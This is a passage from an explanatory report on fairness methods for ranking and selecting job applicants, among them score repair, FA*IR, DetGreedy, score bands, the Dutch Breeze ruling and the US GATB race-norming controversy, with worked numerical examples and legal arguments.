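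Partial repair does not guarantee a particular gap or number of women selected. In the original example, half repair selected 33 women, and a quota of 33 would have selected the same ones. With the wider spread of women's scores, half repair would select 47. An employer who wants a particular share has to try different values of θ on the actual scores until one produces that share. Setting the share directly would be simpler, unless the employer has another reason to want the repaired scores.

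### Minimum shares in a ranked list

Recruiters often read down a list and stop when they have seen enough, so a fair share of women in the top 40 may not help if they are all near the bottom. When Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues searched for economists on XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries, women were 27% of the first 40 results but only 10% of the first ten.

The FA\*IR algorithm sets a minimum number of protected candidates for every point in the list. The user chooses a target share, say 50% women. The minimum is worked out by comparing the list with one filled by coin tosses, where heads adds the best remaining woman and tails the best remaining man. The number of women can fall below the target, but not so far that coin tosses would be unlikely to produce so few. If "unlikely" means 10% of the time or less, the first three places can all go to men, because three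 tosses give no heads 12.5% of the time. Four tosses give no heads only about 6% of the time, so the top four must include at least one woman. The top seven must include at least two women and the top nine at least three.

FA\*IR then uses these minimums to fill the list from the top. If the next position must go to a woman to meet the minimum, it takes the best remaining woman. Otherwise it takes the best remaining person of either sex.

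LinkedIn used a stricter method, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. The algorithm, DetGreedy, sets a minimum and maximum number of people from each group at every position in the ranking. It multiplies the group's target share by the number of positions so far, then rounds down for the minimum and up for the maximum. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy takes the highest scorer remaining in that group. Otherwise it takes the highest scorer remaining among all groups still below their maximums.

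Here is what the two algorithms do with seven men (M) and five women (W), with a target of 50% women.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | M95 | M93 | M91 | W90 | M88 | M86 | M85 | W84 | M83 | W80 |
| FA\*IR | M95 | M93 | M91 | W90 | M88 | M86 | W84 | M85 | W80 | M83 |
| DetGreedy | M95 | W90 | M93 | W84 | M91 | W80 | M88 | W76 | M86 | W72 |

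FA\*IR moves two women up one place each but leaves the same people in the top ten. DetGreedy alternates between the sexes and replaces two men with two women. A "minimum share of 50%" in FA\*IR therefore guarantees less than 50%. The guarantee weakens further when the algorithm adjusts for the number of positions it tests, because even a series of fair coin tosses is likely to look unfair at some point in a long list. For a list of 100, this adjustment lowers the threshold at each position from 10% to about 2%. The minimum in the 100-place example is then 40 women, compared with 50 under full repair.

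Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues report that FA\*IR usually lowers the quality of the people selected less than full repair does. Some of that advantage comes from selecting fewer protected people. A fairer comparison uses German credit data with people under 25 as the protected group, where both methods put 15% of them in the top 100. The loss from leaving out better-qualified people was identical, as the equivalence predicts, but the order of the list differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest gap in qualifications between someone on the list and a less qualified person ranked above them was 0.04 with FA\*IR and 0.17 with full repair. Full repair changes the scores of everyone in the group, including people who would have made the list anyway, while FA\*IR intervenes only where the list would otherwise have too few protected people.

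LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of users of its recruiting tool, half of whom got the new rankings. The target for each search was the share of men and women among the people who matched the recruiter's criteria. The proportion of searches in which both sexes met their minimum throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and got about as many positive replies, and LinkedIn then extended the system to all users. The rise to 95% mostly confirms that the algorithm worked as designed. The replies are better evidence that recruiters found the lists useful, but Geyik and colleagues do not report who got the jobs.

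DetGreedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups. With four or more, two groups can both be due for the same position, and one of them then falls below its minimum. Geyik and colleagues offer another algorithm that avoids this problem by planning several positions ahead. In their simulations, however, DetGreedy was significantly better at keeping high scorers near the top.

### Bands of near-equal scores

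Weerts and colleagues suggested a tie-break within a band of near-equal scores, which is the last point at which an employer can intervene. With a band of 3 points, the employer selects the highest-scoring woman within 3 points of the top remaining score, or the highest-scoring man if no woman is in that range.

The result depends on whether the band moves. Suppose the scores are M92, M91, W90, M89 and W88, and there are three places. A fixed band covers everyone from 89 to 92 until the employer has hired them all. The employer takes the woman with 90 and then the men with 92 and 91, the same three people it would have hired without a band. A sliding band is reset from the highest remaining score after each choice. Once the employer has hired the woman with 90 and the man with 92, the band runs from 88 to 91, and the woman with 88 gets the third place ahead of the man with 91.

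A sliding band with an automatic preference for women is equivalent to a flat bonus. With a 3-point band, the employer picks a man before a woman only if he outscores her by more than 3 points. The same happens if the employer adds 3 points to every woman's score and breaks ties in women's favour. In the example of 500 men and 500 women, an 8-point sliding band would select the same people as full repair.

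Testers can justify treating scores eight points apart as tied on statistical grounds. They commonly set the width of the band at the smallest difference that chance is unlikely to explain. For a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, which is good by the standards of most tests, that is about 8.8 points. An employer who used that band and always preferred women within it would hire slightly more women than men. Uncertainty in the scores is a reason not to rely on small differences, but it does not by itself determine who should get the job. If the employer chose within the band by another method, such as an interview, the band would no longer work like a bonus.

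Kitahara and Okumura rank students both by raw score and by score after bonus points, and require a school to follow the order of two students only where both rankings agree. If two students are close enough that one leads on raw scores and the other leads after the bonus, the school may admit either. The method uses this freedom to give more students a school they prefer.

### When the protected group is ahead

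Methods that select the same people when women are behind can select different people when women are ahead. A minimum share has no effect on a group that already exceeds it, whereas full repair, as explained earlier, reduces the group's lead.

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues show this with scores from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether people will reoffend. They ranked people from least to most likely to reoffend, as someone might when considering reduced sentences. Women made up 19% of the data but 28% of the 1,000 lowest-risk people. A minimum of 20% left their share at 28%, while full repair cut it to 19%. DetGreedy with a 19% target would do much the same, because its maximum also applies to the protected group.

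Whether this is a fault depends on the employer's purpose. An employer who wants only to help a disadvantaged group would prefer a minimum share. But if the aim is to remove any effect of sex from the selection, there seems to be no reason for the method to work in only one direction.

### What later users see

A repaired score can keep affecting decisions after the first selection, whereas a cut-off applies once. Suppose the employer in the example treats its 100 places as a shortlist and then offers jobs to the ten people with the highest scores. If it uses separate cut-offs, the shortlist has 50 men and 50 women, but everyone keeps their raw score, so about nine of the ten jobs go to men. If it repairs the scores and uses them for both steps, five jobs go to men and five to women. LinkedIn's system ranked people in two passes, and its engineers applied DetGreedy after each.

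Passing on the repaired score is useful if everyone who receives it wants the same adjustment, but it can mislead someone who wants a prediction. A manager who sees a new recruit's score of 73 may not know that it was raised from 65, or which number better reflects her ability. Fabris and colleagues describe how decisions at each stage of hiring, from finding candidates to evaluating employees, produce data that influence the other stages. A firm that trains its next model on repaired scores without recording the repair would build the adjustment into that model, and might then repair that model's scores again. It could avoid this by storing both scores and labelling them.

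An outsider may also find it hard to tell that scores were adjusted. A quota is easy to describe, and separate cut-offs become obvious if a rejected man learns that a woman with a lower score got in. But if a university publishes only a final ranking, a bonus may be hidden. *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses* (Yan, Shetiya and colleagues, 2026) studies how an auditor could find one by looking for a set of weights, and a bonus for a few groups, that together reproduce the ranking.

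In one example, eight university applicants take two tests. An applicant who scores 6.9 and 4.2 ranks seventh, while another who scores 6.0 and 3.2 ranks fourth. No formula that rewards higher scores on both tests could put the weaker applicant ahead, so something else must have affected the ranking. Doubling each applicant's first score, adding the second, and giving three applicants 5 extra points reproduces the full ranking.

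The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It is much easier with few tests and few groups, and Yan and colleagues' software handled a real dataset of about 300,000 records with one or two groups receiving bonuses. An auditor can therefore detect a hidden bonus, but needs the complete ranking and everyone's test results, which a rejected applicant rarely has. The method also assumes a weighted sum and the same bonus for everyone in a group. A full repair that gives members of the same group different amounts would break the second assumption, and the auditor could then learn that no simple bonus explains the ranking but not how the scores were changed.

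## Is score repair positive action or the correction of a biased measure?

An employer might add 8 points to a woman's score because the test understated her ability, or because the employer wants to hire more women. The new score is the same either way, so nobody can tell from the formula alone whether the repair corrects a biased measure or is positive action. That depends on what caused the gap between the groups' scores.

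### Two assumptions about groups

Suppose a university wants students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. It cannot observe grit, so it uses applicants' answers to a questionnaire. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, place the quality itself in a "construct space" and the questionnaire score in an "observed space". Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who calls a decision fair has to assume something about how the two spaces are related.

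They describe two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that differences between people's scores closely match the real differences between them. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real quality, so a large gap between their scores must come from how the test measures it.

Each assumption supports a different kind of method. If the scores are accurate, treating people with similar scores similarly is fair, and equalising the groups' results is unfair to the higher-scoring group. If the groups are really equal, equalising their results avoids discrimination, while using the raw scores carries the test's bias into the decision.

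In a middle case, the groups really differ but the test exaggerates the difference. Friedler and colleagues show that both kinds of method then discriminate. Raw scores put the lower-scoring group too far behind, and equal results ignore the real part of the gap.

"We're all equal" can be a factual claim that the groups are equally able. It can also be a moral claim that the groups differ for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, and that the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not. Friedler and colleagues use one assumption for both because the mathematics is identical, but how a repair is classified depends on which claim is meant. If the claim is factual, the repair corrects a mistake about the applicants. If it is moral, the scores may be accurate and the employer has decided to disregard part of the difference between the groups, which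 is much closer to positive action.

In 2015, white test-takers averaged 534 on the mathematics section of the American SAT and black test-takers averaged 428, according to figures quoted in the ranking survey by Zehlike and colleagues. People often attribute the gap to racial and class inequalities early in life. If they are right, the test could measure mathematical skill accurately and the gap could still be unjust.

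### What the choice of method reveals

The survey sorts methods by the two assumptions. A method falls under "we're all equal" if it aims at equal outcomes and its designers say the scores are untrustworthy. It falls under "what you see is what you get" if it aims at equal treatment and its designers take the scores to be accurate.

This leaves out people who trust the scores but still want more equal outcomes. Dwork and colleagues come close to that position. They called their repair "fair affirmative action", but their paper assumes a correct measure of how similar two people are, so Friedler and colleagues place it under "what you see is what you get". Feldman and colleagues' repair changes the data in a very similar way, yet Friedler and colleagues, who helped write the Feldman paper, place it under "we're all equal".

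Partial repair does not fit either assumption neatly. An employer's choice of θ shows how far it moved the scores, but does not show why it moved them.

### The case that repair is preference

Poe (2023) argued in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* that many fairness methods are preferential treatment in technical form. Poe and El Mestari (2024) developed the argument in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*.

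They distinguish two meanings of "bias". In statistics, it means a departure from the true value, but in research on fair machine learning, they say, it has come to mean a departure from equal results between groups. A model can produce unequal results because the groups really differ, or because its data or assumptions are faulty. A method that equalises selection rates removes the gap in both cases. If the groups really differ, it has to rate some people's qualifications too high and others' too low, depending on their group.

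On this view, the applicants never get an objective assessment. In the earlier example, full repair treats a man who scored 73 and a woman who scored 65 as tied before anyone has compared them. The stronger the link between group membership and the outcome that the model predicts, the larger the preference. Poe and El Mestari add that an employer that already knows what result it wants hardly needs machine learning, because a quota would give the same result. This is true of full repair, which selects the same people as a proportional quota.

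They accept some fairness measures, including outreach, measuring the gap, and even dropping a legitimate criterion that disadvantages a group. Poe had also objected to methods that equalise error rates, but the later paper's conclusion covers only methods that equalise selection rates.

Poe and El Mestari also accuse some defenders of an "ought/is" fallacy, which is to believe that people are equal in fact because they ought to be treated as equals. They find this especially odd in people who want to intervene because groups have had unequal chances. If women have had worse training, one would expect some of them to be less well prepared. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes without evidence that a whole gap is bias. It does not work against the moral reading of "we're all equal", which makes no claim about ability, or against someone who has evidence that the test is wrong.

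The main weakness of Poe and El Mestari's argument is that it assumes an objective outcome variable, as they note some other fairness measures do. They trace inaccurate gaps to unrepresentative samples and poor modelling assumptions. But a perfectly representative sample of past hiring decisions still contains the recruiters' prejudices, so a model could predict those decisions without error and be wrong about who can do the job.

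### The case that it often is not

Weerts and colleagues argue that people who class every fairness method as positive action wrongly assume that the data, the model or the decision rule was neutral before anyone intervened.

Even a representative sample can contain biased measurements. A health system might use the past cost of a patient's care to measure the patient's need for care. If one racial group has had less access to doctors, its members will have cost less than equally sick people in other groups, and a model that relies on cost will give them less care. Similarly, arrest records are a poor measure of reoffending where the police arrest members of one group more readily. In hiring, leaving such an error in place gives men an unfair advantage, so Weerts and colleagues see removing it as part of equal treatment. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has made a similar argument about American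 law.

Models can also be less accurate for one group than another. A learning algorithm is usually trained to make as few mistakes as possible overall, so if most of its examples are men, it may learn little about women. Heart disease can present differently in women, and giving a medical model the patient's sex may help it detect the disease in women without making it less accurate for men. Weerts and colleagues do not consider this real preferential treatment. Score repair cannot correct the model's lower accuracy for women, because it keeps them in the order in which the model ranked them.

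The decision rule is a further choice. Austria's public employment service used a model to predict job seekers' prospects, and gave less support to those with the best and worst chances. Sweden uses such predictions to give extra support to those with the worst chances. Both policies could rest on accurate forecasts. As a defence of score repair, this is the weakest of the three points. It shows that an employer should justify its cut-off, but an employer that raises only women's scores when all the scores are accurate is still preferring women. Weerts and colleagues accept that some decision rules are positive action.

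They also doubt methods that equalise selection rates. Such a method does not model how the bias arose, so equal rates do not guarantee that the new scores are more accurate. They compare a model that simply adds points for group membership to a "mechanical thumb", and expect courts to reject it unless membership is causally connected to the outcome.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both would call it preferential treatment to close a gap that reflects a real difference in qualifications. They disagree more about who has to produce evidence. Poe and El Mestari in effect treat the measured gap as real until someone shows a fault in the sample or the model. Weerts and colleagues suggest a duty to justify using an outcome variable associated with a protected characteristic. If there is no evidence either way, the first view implies that an employer should leave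 the scores alone, while the second implies that it should explain why it relies on them at all.

### The Breeze ruling

In 2023 the Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change its matching algorithm. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) describe the case in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*. Breeze has about 30,000 active users a month and shows each only a handful of profiles a day. The algorithm uses profile texts and past "likes" to choose profiles likely to lead to a match. Breeze suspected that it showed users with dark skin or of non-Dutch origin less often than others.

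In decision 2023-82, the Institute noted that users may prefer whomever they like. But Breeze provides a service, and the law forbids it to give some users worse access because of their ethnicity. The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm did not use photographs or data on ethnicity. It did find indirect discrimination, because the algorithm put one group at a disadvantage. Breeze had offered no justification, so the Institute told the company that it was both allowed and obliged to remove the disadvantage.

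Breeze had also asked whether it could raise the disadvantaged users' chances of a match. The Institute replied that doing this to prevent discrimination would not be positive discrimination, because it would put those users in a more equal position, not a privileged one. Breeze shows so few profiles that showing some people more often means showing others less. On the Institute's view, then, a measure is not preferential merely because it takes something from another person. The Institute had been stricter with Eindhoven University of Technology, which for a time reserved all its academic vacancies for women. It ruled against that programme and approved it only after the university limited it to disciplines where women held less than 35% of posts.

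The Breeze decision supports Weerts and colleagues, who cite it, but it is limited as a precedent because the Institute's decisions are advisory and the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicions without testing them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that only a statistical analysis could establish that the algorithm put anyone at a disadvantage, and they think Breeze might even have been able to justify it. The decision therefore shows what follows if an algorithm disadvantages a group, but gives little help in finding out whether it does.

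It also leaves open how much of the gap Breeze should remove. Some of it may come from users' preferences. More may come from popularity bias, the tendency of recommendation algorithms to promote popular items more than their popularity warrants. Some users would still appear less often if Breeze removed only this exaggeration, but showing everyone equally often would also offset the preferences that the Institute said users were free to have.

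### Dividing an 8-point gap

The same problem arises in hiring. In the earlier example with 100 places, the men average 60 and the women 52. Suppose the test measures men correctly but scores every woman 5 points too low. The women's real average is then 57, so 5 points of the 8-point gap are measurement bias and 3 are a real difference in the applicants' preparation.

| Points added to women's scores | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Raw score a man needs | Raw score a woman needs |
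| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81 | 19 | 0.23 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 63 | 37 | 0.59 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 72.8 | 64.8 |

Adding 5 points corrects the test. About 18 men lose places they had only because the test understated the women's ability. Poe and El Mestari's objection fails for this part of the repair.

Adding the other 3 points is preferential treatment. Another 13 men, with real scores between 71.5 and 72.8, lose their places to women with real scores between 69.8 and 71.5. The differences are small, but each of these men is better qualified than any of the women who replace them. The employer may have good reasons for preferring the women, but those reasons don't make the extra points a correction of the test.

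Even perfectly accurate scores would give an impact ratio of 0.59 here, below the four-fifths threshold. To reach 0.8, the employer would have to add about 6.7 points, of which 1.7 would be preference. An employer who adjusts θ until it meets the four-fifths rule is therefore choosing a result without measuring how biased the test is.

Leaving the scores alone is a larger mistake than full repair in this example, because raw scores understate the women's average by 5 points, while full repair overstates it by 3. Whenever bias makes up more than half of a gap, full repair brings the group's average closer to the truth than no repair does. If the employer knows only that the bias is between 0 and 8 points, adding 4 is a sensible way to limit the error, because the average will then be wrong by at most 4. The employer still would not know whether it had preferred anyone.

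### Why the scores cannot show the split

The employer in the example would see that women averaged 52 and men 60, but would not know that the split was 5 and 3. It would see the same averages if women's true average was 60 and the test took off 8 points, if their true average was 52 and the test was accurate, or if the test added 2 points to their scores and the real gap was 10. Testing more applicants would give a more precise estimate of the 8-point gap, but would not help the employer work out how much of it was bias in the test and how much was a real difference.

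More information about each applicant helps a little. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on a protected characteristic after accounting for features relevant to the task. If men rank above women with the same experience and qualifications, something is probably wrong. But somebody has to decide which features are relevant, and those features can be biased too. If one of them is a previous manager's rating, and managers underrate women, comparing people with equal ratings will hide the bias.

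The absence of a gap proves little either. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the biases cancel out in the overall results. Individual women would still have scores that were too high or too low.

To divide the gap, the employer needs evidence from outside the scores, and there are several places to look:

- **A second measure of the same quality.** Weerts and colleagues suggest checking predicted healthcare costs against the number of chronic conditions a patient has. They report that when Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used American algorithm, costs turned out to be a poor guide to need when race was taken into account. An employer could compare test scores with work samples that assessors mark without knowing who produced them.
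- **Later performance.** If women hired with 70 do the job as well as men hired with 75, the test may understate women by 5 points. But the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done, and managers' ratings may share the test's bias. The comparison is also harder to interpret when a test predicts performance imperfectly, as all tests do.
- **Individual questions.** Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT worked differently for African American test-takers. This kind of analysis can find questions that are out of line with the rest, though it would miss a bias that affected every question equally.
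- **Experiments.** An employer could give the model pairs of CVs that are identical except for signs of the applicant's sex. This would measure one source of bias in points, but not the effect of, say, a penalty for career breaks.

Published research on how a bias arises in the same setting can also help. For a model used in a hospital, this could include studies of unequal access to healthcare in that area. All this evidence is unlikely to produce an exact figure. An employer might conclude that the bias is probably between 3 and 6 points, which would justify some repair but not the full 8.

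The split also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Friedler and colleagues imagine one college that wants students who have already achieved a lot when they apply, and another that wants students with high innate potential. Suppose the 3 points in the example exist because women's previous employers gave them less training. The points reflect a real difference in ability if the employer wants people who can do the job on the first day. If it wants people who will be good after six months of training, some of them may also be measurement bias.

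An employer could abuse this by redefining the job until the whole gap counted as bias. One check is whether its other decisions fit the definition. A firm that says it hires for potential should presumably train its recruits and also be interested in men with little training.

### Bias within a group

So far the example has assumed that the test lowers every woman's score by the same amount. More often, the bias will have a cause that affects only some women. Suppose the model takes 10 points off anyone who has had a career break, although breaks don't affect how well people do the job. Half the women have had one, so the bias against women averages 5 points. The employer adds 5 points to every woman's score and hires everyone with 72 or more.

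| | Real score | Raw score | Score after adding 5 | Result | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman with a career break | 73 | 63 | 68 | Rejected | Hired |
| Woman without a break | 68 | 68 | 73 | Hired | Rejected |

The correction is exactly right on average but produces the wrong decision for both women. The woman whom the model penalised gets back half the points she lost, while the other gets a preference. Adding 8 points would bring the first woman only to 71, still below the cut-off. A man who lost 10 points for a career break would get nothing back.

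Score repair that keeps the order within each group cannot fix this, because the women are ranked in the wrong order relative to each other. Such repair can fully correct a bias only if the bias leaves each group in the right order, as when it lowers every score in a group by the same amount. Weerts and colleagues make the related point that nobody can tell which people a measurement error affected most without assumptions about how the error arose.

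They therefore prefer to fix the measurement itself, by choosing a better outcome for the model to predict, collecting different data or modelling the error explicitly. Here the employer could stop the model from penalising career breaks. That would also help men who had taken one, and the employer would not need to know anyone's sex. Score repair makes more sense when an employer has good evidence that a test understates a group but cannot find the cause, or cannot change the model because it buys the scores from another firm.

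### If the protected group scores higher

An employer's purpose becomes clearer when the protected group has the higher average score. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues distinguishes methods that protect one designated group from methods that treat any group as a possible victim of discrimination. Suppose the test still gives women 5 points too few, but next year's women have a raw average of 60 and the men 52. The employer could follow any of three policies.

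| Policy | Women 8 points behind | Women 8 points ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove any gap | Add 8 to women's scores | Take 8 from women's scores |
| Remove a gap only when women are behind | Add 8 to women's scores | Do nothing |
| Correct the known bias | Add 5 to women's scores | Add 5 to women's scores |

Removing any gap makes sense if the employer believes the groups are really equal, or if it wants equal results for their own sake. But it is hard to call this help for a disadvantaged group, because in the second year it takes 8 points from people whose test scores were already 5 points too low.

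An employer that removes a gap only when women are behind is taking positive action, even if it says it is correcting the test and that tests are only ever biased against women. If that is so, the women who lead by 8 points should be leading by more, and the employer should raise their scores too. If it stops as soon as women draw level, it is pursuing representation.

Correcting the known bias can therefore widen a gap. Here it would increase the women's lead from 8 points to 13. An employer that wants to correct the test has to accept this, and also raise men's scores if it finds that the test understates men. If it looks only for errors that hurt women, each correction may be accurate, but its choice of which errors to look for is still a preference.

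This difference matters under the Dutch Equal Treatment Act, whose exception for positive discrimination covers measures that favour women or members of an ethnic or cultural minority. An employer who raised men's scores could not rely on that exception and would presumably have to show that the test was biased against men.

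## What happened when American job-test scores were adjusted by race?

During the 1980s, public employment offices in many American states adjusted job-test scores by race. The test was the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, had used since 1947. A committee of scientists later defended the adjustment, although it had found no bias in the test against black or Hispanic applicants. It reasoned that the test predicted job performance so weakly that selecting by score turned away many capable people, a disproportionate share of them black or Hispanic.

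### From cut-offs to a ranking

The GATB tested verbal and numerical ability, perception and coordination. Employment offices at first used it only to screen out weak candidates, setting low minimum scores on a few relevant aptitudes for each of about 450 occupations. Then the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt found a way to apply results from studies of some 500 jobs to all 12,000 American occupations, and the Service concluded that offices would do better to rank everyone and refer the top scorers to employers. In 1981 the Service began encouraging states to try this, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999). About 30 states were doing so by 1991, some in only one office, and no office relied on the ranking for most of its referrals.

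Ranking applicants made the gaps between groups matter much more than low cut-offs had. Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), a paper highly critical of the adjustment, put the average black score about one standard deviation below the white average and the average Hispanic score about half a standard deviation below. Even with a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, a cut-off that 20% of white applicants pass lets through only 4% of black applicants. Employers whose tests had such results might have to prove in court that the tests were job-related. The Service feared that employers would avoid the GATB altogether, so it removed the gaps from the scores.

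### One raw score, three percentiles

An office turned an applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then looked up each score in a table for the applicant's group, which was black, Hispanic or "other" (mostly white and Asian), and reported the corresponding percentile. The figures below show how a raw score of 300 was converted. They are from the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* (1991), which listed the Department of Labor among its sources.

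| Type of job | Black applicant | Hispanic applicant | White applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machinists, cabinet-makers, toolmakers | 79 | 62 | 39 |
| Accountants, nurses, engineers, editors | 87 | 74 | 47 |
| Helpers in agriculture and manufacturing | 59 | 41 | 42 |

This is full repair onto a common scale, because the reported score is the applicant's rank within their own group, F_g(x), multiplied by 100. For one job family, the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 report, gives the example of a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327. Both received a 70. Raising the black applicant's score to 327 would have put the two in the same place in the queue. (In the helper jobs, the table left a Hispanic applicant one point behind a white applicant with the same raw score.)

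The conversion could equalise referral rates only if applicants resembled the workers whose scores were used to make the tables. Those workers had taken the GATB in earlier studies, and the committee described all the samples as "idiosyncratic convenience samples". The Service had also pooled workers from different jobs before measuring the gap between minority and majority scores. In the committee's invented example, minority applicants average 6 points less than majority applicants in each of two jobs, but 7 points less when the jobs are pooled, because more of them apply for the job with the lower scores. The committee wanted the Service to measure the gap within each job and average the results.

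To see how much this mattered, the committee applied the official adjustment to workers' scores in 72 jobs, setting the cut-off for each job so that half the non-minority workers passed. The typical pass rate for minority workers was 55%, a small overshoot. But these people already held the jobs, and the gap may have been larger among applicants.

### The Justice Department objects

In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the head of civil rights at the Justice Department, wrote to the director of the Employment Service that the scoring was unlawful. According to *Issues in Equity and Law*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1989 report, Reynolds held that the law allowed racial preferences only where a particular employer had discriminated seriously and persistently and nothing else would remedy it. The Service gave the same preference for every employer that asked for workers,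 including those that had never discriminated. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that courts had already approved several kinds of score adjustment, including one that added 250 points to every minority candidate's score in a promotion exam.

The two departments agreed that the Service would stop extending the system while the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, studied it. The Council appointed a 14-member committee under John Hartigan, a Yale statistician. The committee's report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, came out in 1989. It did not settle the legal dispute, because the committee's task was to examine the test and the effects of the adjustment.

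### The argument from imperfect prediction

The committee estimated the test's validity, meaning the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, at about 0.3 on average, where 0 means no prediction and 1 means perfect prediction. It also found that black and white workers with the same score performed about equally well. If anything, the score slightly overstated how well the black workers would do. So the committee could not justify adding points to black applicants' scores by arguing that the test underestimated their future performance. An employer could make that argument in the earlier example, where the test scored every woman 5 points too low.

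Its argument starts instead with whether two workers who perform equally well on the job had the same chance of passing the test.

Let m be the gap between the average white and black test scores, and r the test's validity within each group. Measure scores and performance in standard deviations, set the white averages at 0, and assume that both groups have the same spread. The average black test score is then −m. One regression line fits both groups, so for anyone with test score t,

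expected performance = rt.

Average performance is therefore 0 for white applicants and −rm for black applicants, where r is the test's validity and m is the gap in test scores. If the test gap is 1 and the validity is 0.3, the performance gap is only 0.3.

Now take people whose performance is p and work back to their test scores. Within a group, the expected score is the group's average score plus r times the distance between p and the group's average performance. For white workers that gives

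0 + r(p − 0) = rp,

and for black workers

−m + r(p + rm) = rp − (1 − r²)m.

Among equally good workers, black workers score lower by (1 − r²)m on average, where r is the test's validity and m is the full score gap between the groups. At a validity of 0.3, that is 91% of the full gap. The difference shrinks as validity rises, from the full gap when the test predicts nothing to zero when it predicts perfectly.

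Suppose the average black test score is one standard deviation below the average white score, and an office refers everyone who scores high enough to be in the top fifth of white test-takers. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a white worker whose performance is one standard deviation above the white average has about a 29% chance of referral. An equally good black worker has about a 6% chance. The test is bad at finding good workers in either group, but a white worker whom it underrates is more likely to clear the cut-off anyway because the average white score is higher.

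The committee's own "performance-based" adjustment adds (1 − r²)m to each minority score, and the committee calculated the same 0.91 standard deviations for a validity of 0.3 and a gap of 1. This is a partial repair, with θ = 1 − r² in the earlier notation, and it gives each of the two workers described above a 29% chance. Full repair adds the remaining 0.09, which overshoots slightly and gives the black worker a 32% chance. The committee thought the difference negligible and slightly preferred full repair because it was easier to administer. But it noted that the performance-based adjustment would shrink as tests improved, and so might be easier to defend in court. At a validity of 0.8, the adjustment would be only 36% of the gap.

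### Two ways to count mistakes

The committee illustrated the stakes with a study of 91 white and 45 black carpenters who took the GATB and whose supervisors rated their work. The committee chose arbitrary cut-offs for passing the test and for counting as a good worker.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
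| Poor workers who passed | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| People who passed but were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| People who failed but were good workers | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

All four rows describe the same 136 people, but the top two make the test look unfair to black carpenters and the bottom two make it look unfair to white carpenters. The National Academies' committee acknowledged that a test cannot be fair in both ways unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same distributions of scores and performance. The committee gave priority to the chances of good workers, because the test's failings should not fall more heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination".

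Gottfredson objected that this was a political choice presented as a scientific one, because nothing in the statistics favours the top two rows over the bottom two. The derivation proves that equally good workers have unequal chances, but not that an employer ought to equalise them. The committee partly conceded this when it wrote that psychometrics alone could not settle how to use the test fairly, though it also claimed "scientific grounds" for the adjustment.

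### The cost in performance

Full repair makes the referred workers slightly less productive on average. In the example with a validity of 0.3, the white workers in the top fifth would perform about 0.42 standard deviations above the average white applicant, while the black workers referred after full repair would perform about 0.12 above.

The committee calculated that within-group norming would raise the share of minority applicants referred from 4% to 20% and lower the correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20. The benefit of testing is proportional to that correlation, so an employer would lose about a tenth of that benefit, or about a fifth if the test overstated black workers' performance as much as some studies suggested. The committee considered this loss trivial for an employer taking one applicant in three, but more serious for one with 10 or 20 candidates per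 job. The Portland Observer's *Racially Based Score Adjustments Deemed Justified for Widely Used Employment Test* (1989) reported that the committee also rejected the Department of Labor's claim that wider use of the test would save employers about $80 billion a year.

Gottfredson replied that the committee's choice of statistical corrections had led it to underestimate the test's validity. If the true validity were 0.5, the argument from imperfect prediction would justify removing only 75% of the gap, and removing all of it would go well beyond that.

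She also reworked the carpenter data. An adjustment that gave good black and white carpenters similar chances would let 14 of the 16 good black carpenters pass, up from 8, but also 17 of the 29 poor ones, up from 5. More than half of the black carpenters who passed would then be poor workers, a real drawback that the committee said little about. But the carpenters are an unusual case. Supervisors rated 78% of the white carpenters and 36% of the black carpenters as good, which implies a performance gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. With a validity of 0.3, the test scores would predict a gap of about 0.4. Either these black carpenters were much weaker than their scores predicted or the supervisors underrated them, and either way the sample is a poor guide to other jobs.

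### What applicants and employers knew

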